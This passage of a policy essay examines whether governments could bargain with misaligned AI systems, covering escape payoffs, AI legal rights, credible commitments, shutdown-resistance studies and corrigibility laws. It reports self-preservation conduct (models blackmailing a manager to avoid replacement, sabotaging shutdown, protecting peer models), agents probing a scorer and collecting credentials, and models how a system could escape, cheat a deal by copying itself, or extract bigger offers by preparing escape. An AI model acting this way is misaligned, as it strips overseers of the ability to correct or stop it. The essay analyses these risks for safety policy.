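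A threat or offer can work only if the system's goals are stable enough that the reward or penalty will still matter to it when the time comes. The system must also understand the terms, believe them, and be able to act on them. It doesn't have to be conscious. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, says that AI systems only have to "act like they're able to make deals". Saying that a system values something here means only that the prospect of getting it changes what the system does.

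The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 would have been hard to bargain with. They let their own runs end, so a threat to end those runs might not have deterred them. If METR is right, they were trying to get information about the scorer. OpenAI could perhaps have stopped some of them by truthfully telling them that nobody was checking their transcripts, but agents that suspected a trap in the test had little reason to believe a message from the people running it.

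It is also unclear whether a government would be making a deal with one running copy of the model or with every copy, and a promise from one copy may not bind the others.

### A choice between staying and leaving

Suppose a system values leaving its owner at 100 if it gets away and at 0 if the authorities catch it. With a 70 percent chance of capture, leaving is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30. A system that values staying at 10 will leave. It will stay if someone offers it terms worth 35, or if the chance of capture rises to 95 percent, which cuts the value of leaving to 5.

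Restricting a system's rogue options reduces the reward needed to secure its cooperation, and a larger reward reduces the restriction needed, though *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* treats the two as separate tools. If a successful escape is worth 100 to the system and capture is worth nothing, an 85 percent chance of capture makes trying to leave worth 15, so an offer of 16 would be enough to keep it.

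A stop order makes a system harder to control because it lowers the value of staying with its owner. If obeying means deletion, the system gains by trying to escape even if the chance of success is only 5 percent. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) distinguishes deletion from suspension, which stores the system's weights and current state so that it can run again. A system that values suspension highly enough would obey an order to suspend, even if it would resist deletion.

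| Situation | Value of leaving | Value of staying or obeying | What the system does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% chance of capture | 30 | 10 | Leaves |
| 70%, with a better offer | 30 | 35 | Stays |
| 95% chance of capture | 5 | 10 | Stays |
| 95%, and an order to accept deletion | 5 | 0 | Resists |
| 95%, and an order to accept suspension | 5 | 8 | Obeys |

These numbers are only illustrative, and officials would have to guess the real ones. The system's own estimate of the odds also matters, so a 95 percent chance of capture won't deter a system that thinks the chance is 50 percent.

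The calculation also assumes that the system must either stay or leave, but software can do both by accepting the offer and sending a copy elsewhere. Suppose the system loses what it was offered if the authorities catch the copy. At a 70 percent chance of capture, cheating is worth 0.3 × (35 + 100) = 40.5, more than the 35 it gets for keeping the bargain. The offer would have to rise to about 43 to match the value of cheating.

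*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests making systems cheaper to satisfy by training them to prefer modest, certain payments. Such a system would take $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If the values in the example are amounts of money, and the system cares about the square root of what it gets, a 30 percent chance of 100 is worth the same to it as a certain 9, so it would stay for the original 10. But developers would be relying on training to produce the right attitude to risk in a system whose training had already failed to produce the right goals.

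#### Making capture worse

A government could instead try to make capture more unpleasant. At a 70 percent chance of capture, the original system would stay only if it valued capture at about −29 or lower, so it would have to expect something considerably worse than deletion.

*Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 post by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, discusses paying AI systems that conspire against their developers. In response, one reader wanted to make the outcome of a failed rebellion as bad as possible for the AI. Another called this immoral and quoted the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who thinks that AI systems could well matter morally and that any punishment should meet at least the standards we apply to people. Carlsmith also fears a world in which powerful agents routinely threaten to harm what others value, because they will sometimes carry out the threats.

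His practical argument is persuasive even to someone who doubts that AI systems can suffer. A government that established the practice might later face systems strong enough to use it in return. Raising the chance of capture avoids this problem because it deters a system without anyone having to do anything worse to it than delete it.

### How an offer can reward threats to leave

If a government gives 35 to a system that would otherwise leave, a system that was content with 10 has a reason to say it is leaving too. A system can also get a larger offer by preparing to escape. If it improves its chance of success from 30 to 50 percent, the government has to offer more than 50 instead of more than 30.

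Payments for confessions have a similar problem. Transformer describes a hypothetical offer of $5,000 for each piece of evidence that a system has schemed in the past. This could give a system a reason to scheme, keep the evidence and sell it later.

Governments often refuse to pay ransoms because refusing discourages people from taking hostages. In the discussion of *Making deals with early schemers*, a defender of deals replied that this reasoning doesn't apply to a system that is already misaligned (has goals its developers didn't intend), because its developers are better off hearing its offer. That is true of a single system, but a government will deal with many, and later ones may learn from their training data what earlier ones were paid for.

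Officials could reduce the danger by paying for something they can check, such as a flaw in a safety test, and by setting the terms before any system makes a demand. Another commenter suggested promising to reward systems that later turn out to have passed up chances to sabotage research. A system wouldn't have to confess or threaten anything to qualify, but it might wait years to find out whether people kept the promise.

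### Salib and Goldstein's case for rights

A larger offer would be to give AI systems legal rights. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages could make peace more profitable than conflict. The AI system itself would hold these rights, unlike in the algorithmic corporation, which Salib and Goldstein also worked on.

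Salib and Goldstein are concerned with AI systems that have roughly human abilities and goals of their own. People can easily control much weaker systems, and much stronger ones might have nothing to fear or gain from people. Salib and Goldstein model humans and AI systems as two players who can each attack or ignore the other. A human "attack" includes shutting a system down or retraining it, as any software company does with a product that doesn't work as intended. An AI attack is anything a system does that could stop humans from pursuing their goals.

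In each cell, the AI's payoff comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **AI attacks** | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by leaving them alone. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

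Salib and Goldstein argue that extra penalties don't help, because the AI already expects to lose everything if humans get their way. The stay-or-leave example has the same problem, since capture is already worth 0.

#### Why a right not to be deleted isn't enough

The two authors first consider protecting AI systems from deletion while letting owners keep all the benefits of the systems' work. They suppose that when humans exploit the AI and it obeys, this protection moves 1,500 from humans to the AI, leaving the AI with 1,500 and humans with 3,500. The AI then gets more by obeying than the 1,000 it would get from a war, and humans still get more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

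This peace depends on the exact payoffs. If a successful one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans can't give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. The AI might also doubt the promise, since humans would gain by breaking it. If humans expected AI systems to become stronger, they would have a reason to attack while they could still win.

#### How trade changes the game

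Contracts make both sides better off. An AI might, for example, trade a vaccine formula for computing power. A contract not to destroy each other would be of little use, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court can enforce a small sale, and each sale gives both sides a reason to preserve the other. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue so that others couldn't simply destroy it or its property.

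Salib and Goldstein suppose that each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have taken by force, so trading becomes the better strategy. They also cite research linking trade to peace, such as evidence that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today.

The result depends on how long both sides expect trade to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, so they give distant trades the same weight as immediate ones. They say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but with their numbers, discounting could mean that no number of trades is enough. If there is a fixed chance after each trade that the relationship ends, the expected value of all the trades is 3 divided by that chance. This exceeds 5,000 only if the chance is below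 0.06 percent. With one trade a week, that allows roughly a 3 percent risk each year that trade ends. An AI whose developer replaces its models every few months would probably expect a much higher risk. Larger trades would help, and Salib and Goldstein say their figures are only schematic.

Trade that benefits both sides also doesn't guarantee peace. Attacking is still the best response to an opponent who is about to attack, so each side has to trust the other to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AI systems rights would help by showing that humans intend to trade.

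#### Whether people would still have anything to sell

Trade keeps the peace only while people can offer something useful to an AI system. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, which they illustrate with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in earnings, so she pays a slower accountant $300. In the same way, an AI could do every job better than people and still hire them to maintain its servers.

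This works if computing power is what limits the AI, because people don't need AI chips to live. If energy is the limit, people compete with the AI for it, and the paper concedes that the AI would have reason to take the power supply and let them starve.

In a discussion of *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. A co-author replied that this depends largely on whether people keep some advantage in producing something. Even then, people could remain useful while owning very little.

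#### Whether rights would make AI systems more dangerous

An AI could also use its earnings to become strong enough that it no longer needed to trade. Salib and Goldstein accept that granting rights increases the risk if it makes a system that people might have defeated too strong to defeat. They still think rights reduce risk overall, because their model predicts almost immediate conflict without rights. Someone who thinks ordinary monitoring and shutdowns would contain most such systems has much less reason to grant them rights.

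The proposed rights would be conditional on AI systems not using their wealth to increase their ability to harm people. They would not include rights to reproduction, self-improvement or privacy. But an AI that could buy computing power could use it to run copies of itself, so the government would still have to monitor it closely.

A podcast interview with Salib, AXRP's *44* (2025), raises the question of whether companies could profit from making AI systems with rights. A developer that no longer owned the system's work would need another way to recover its costs, perhaps a share of the system's income. Salib and Goldstein's plan might keep the peace with an independent system, but it wouldn't return the system to its owner, which is a problem for governments that want responsible owners.

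*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and would give AI systems inalienable ownership of their weights and the computing power they need to exist. Taken literally, this could prevent a government from seizing the servers of a system that had committed crimes. Alexander and Simon's approach is more compatible with public safety. They argue that even if American law recognised AI systems as persons with a right to continue existing, it could still require them to have an off-switch, much as it allows quarantine and pre-trial detention. They don't think today's language models qualify as persons.

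### Who could enforce a promise to an AI system

The 2025–2026 proposals for smaller deals don't require such sweeping changes. *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on systems that are misaligned but too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over. It argues that these systems might accept payment to reveal their misalignment and cooperate, because they have few better options. In one of its scenarios, a developer never learns that an early model is misaligned and later deploys a more capable one that takes over. The paper suggests that a deal with the early model could have prevented this.

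A system could lose a great deal by accepting. Once it confesses, its developer can retrain it or decline to release it. Salib told Transformer that the system then has no part in the cooperative future it was supposed to gain from. The system also normally forgets a conversation when it ends, while the humans remember what the system revealed. The post therefore proposes that companies promise compensation for these losses.

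Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic made real offers to Claude 3 Opus. They gave the model a chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, and in some cases also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. According to Transformer, the model took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000. But the money changed the model's behaviour no more than the chance to raise its objection with Fish, who works on the welfare of AI models. The experiment shows that a model will accept an offer, but provides little evidence that the payment persuaded it.

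#### Trusts and honest messages

An AI system can't sue a company that breaks a promise to it. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) addresses this problem. One solution is for the company to make its promise to people who can sue, such as the trustees of a fund set up for purposes the system chose. American law already allows something similar for pets. A pet can't own money, but its owner can leave money in trust for its care and name someone to enforce the trust. In many US states, a trust for a non-charitable purpose other than animal care can last no more than 21 years, which might be too short for a long-term promise to an AI.

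Delay makes a promise less valuable. *Making deals with early schemers* proposes keeping most of the payment in escrow until people can judge whether the system cooperated. If the system sees a 10 percent chance each year that the promise will lapse, $100 in ten years is worth about $35 to it now. Paying part of the money in advance would help, as a commenter pointed out, and would give the system some evidence that the rest was coming.

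The system also has to know that the offer is real. Researchers often test models in fictional situations, so a model has good reason to suspect that an offer is another test. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* is a sample policy that a company could adopt to make its statements believable. In the proposal it builds on, the company would mark genuine offers with an "honest" tag and compensate systems that it had deceived in safety tests. The drawback is that many useful tests depend on deception. A developer can also train a model to believe almost anything, including that a false tag is genuine, so the tag is only as reliable as the company and whoever holds the weights.

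#### Whether a government is more credible

A government will probably outlast any AI company, and it can put a promise into law. It can also make promises a company can't, such as not issuing a stop order against a system that surrenders. A government can also override a company's promises. For example, Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of models it has released for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases such as a legal requirement.

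A later Congress can repeal a law that backs a promise to an AI system. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts with savings banks when Congress changed the rules. The banks could sue, but an AI system would need a human trustee to sue for it. Elected officials would also face pressure to break a promise to a system that had harmed people. American police may lawfully lie to suspects, and the training data of a model trained on much of the internet probably includes that fact.

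In the most credible offer, the government would promise in law not to shut the system down or take its fund, the company would promise to store its weights, and an independent trustee would already hold the money. This arrangement would take months to set up, so it would need to be in place before an emergency to be of any use.

### What models do when told they will be shut down

Tests of how models react to shutdown give some evidence of whether they have the stable goals that bargaining requires. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) tested 16 models from several developers. Each could read and send email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that a manager planned to replace it and learned an embarrassing fact about him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the manager in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1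 in 79 percent.

Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and had seen no such behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which its output stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which its output stated that it was a test. If these statements reflected the model's actual assessment, the difference is worrying because it suggests that tests understate the danger. But the model may have stated that the situation was real only as part of playing a role. Anthropic has reported much lower blackmail rates for newer Claude models, though these models are also better at recognising tests.

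Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran a simpler test, described in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025). Models worked on a series of easy problems and received a warning that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when told not to. This happened in up to 97 percent of runs, depending on the model and instructions.

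#### Self-preservation or confusing instructions

Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, examined an earlier version of Palisade's test and concluded that the models were probably confused about their priorities, because they had been told both to finish the task and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. In a later paper, Palisade used clearer instructions and still found resistance in some models, but it confirmed that wording made a large difference. Models resisted more when the instructions suggested that they would never run again.

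Governments would need a different response for each explanation. If models resist because they want to finish a task, a clear order should be enough. If they resist because they want to survive, an order may fail and an offer might work. If they are acting out a familiar story about a dangerous AI, they could treat an offer as part of the story. The tested models' sensitivity to wording suggests that they didn't have goals stable enough for a long-term bargain.

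An offer about a system's own survival might also fail to address what the system cares about. Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, reported that several models interfered with the shutdown of another model, although nobody had asked them to protect it. Resistance seems to be rare outside tests, judging by the incidents Perez studied.

### Training a system to accept oversight

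Developers can try to train a model to accept correction, retraining and shutdown even when it disagrees, a property AI safety researchers call corrigibility. In the stay-or-leave example, successful training would reduce the value of an unauthorised escape to zero, so developers would not need threats or offers to keep the system from leaving.

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in early 2026 and uses in training, asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development. Claude may object openly or refuse to take part in what it considers wrong, but it should not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly says that its models should not pursue self-preservation or accumulate credentials as goals in themselves.

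#### Governments, thieves and rogue employees

The constitution lists three kinds of principals, the parties whose instructions Claude should act on: Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. A government agency that uses Claude counts as a business or user, not as a separate kind of principal, and a government order to shut Claude down would ordinarily go through Anthropic. When principals disagree about safety, Anthropic's official processes have the final say. The constitution's stated reason is that current laws and norms make Anthropic responsible for Claude, not that the company is especially wise.

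If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, or that an employee is training it without authorisation, it should stop helping and become "safely passive and non-participatory". It still shouldn't resist being shut down or retrained. The same applies if Anthropic engages in extreme misconduct through its official processes. Claude should also refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. To judge legitimacy, it should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether that power remains accountable, and whether they are acting openly.

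These rules leave some questions about a government takeover unanswered. If Congress lawfully transferred responsibility for Claude to a federal agency, the constitution's reasoning would support accepting the agency's oversight. It would look like theft if officials secretly copied the weights. A disputed seizure under an old emergency law would be harder to classify, and Claude would have to judge it from the information its new operators chose to show it. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-purpose models, so a specialised military model might follow different rules.

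A published document is weak evidence of how a model will behave. OpenAI's agents collected credentials for days in July 2026 despite the Model Spec, although most of them ran on an unreleased research model. Training is also reversible, because someone who steals a model's weights can retrain the model to follow their orders.

### Whether a law could require such training

A legislature could require developers to train their models to accept lawful shutdown, but it would have trouble checking that they had succeeded. A model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Perez's review of about 130 sources found engineering progress on resistance to shutdown but no robust solution. A law could reasonably require developers to use the best available methods and publish their test results, but not to guarantee that their models will accept shutdown.

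The AI Kill Switch Act would give owners a reason to train their systems to accept shutdown, because a system that sabotaged a shutdown could bring on an emergency order. Officials would not have to specify how to do the training. Inspectors can also test the off switch that the bill requires more easily than they can test a model's dispositions. Perez recommends a duty to maintain ways of stopping an agent at each point where someone could interrupt it, along with safeguards for when a stop fails.

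A training law would also have to say whose orders the system should accept. Requiring it to obey any official would concentrate power and help impostors. A safer law would require the system to let authorised people shut it down, without requiring it to carry out their other instructions. An official could still misuse that power to shut down a useful system, but couldn't use it to direct the system against anyone. A rule limited to shutdown would probably also raise fewer free-speech objections than one that prescribed what a model says.

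Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that governments can't simply impose alignment on every AI company in the world. Openly published models are a particular problem, because anyone with the weights can train away a model's acceptance of shutdown. For these models, a ban on deliberately training or instructing a system to resist lawful shutdown would be easier to enforce than a duty to train it well. Prosecutors could use a developer's training data and instructions as evidence, without proving what the model would do in an emergency. The ban would also apply to people who release agents designed to keep running whatever anyone does, as long as investigators can find those people.
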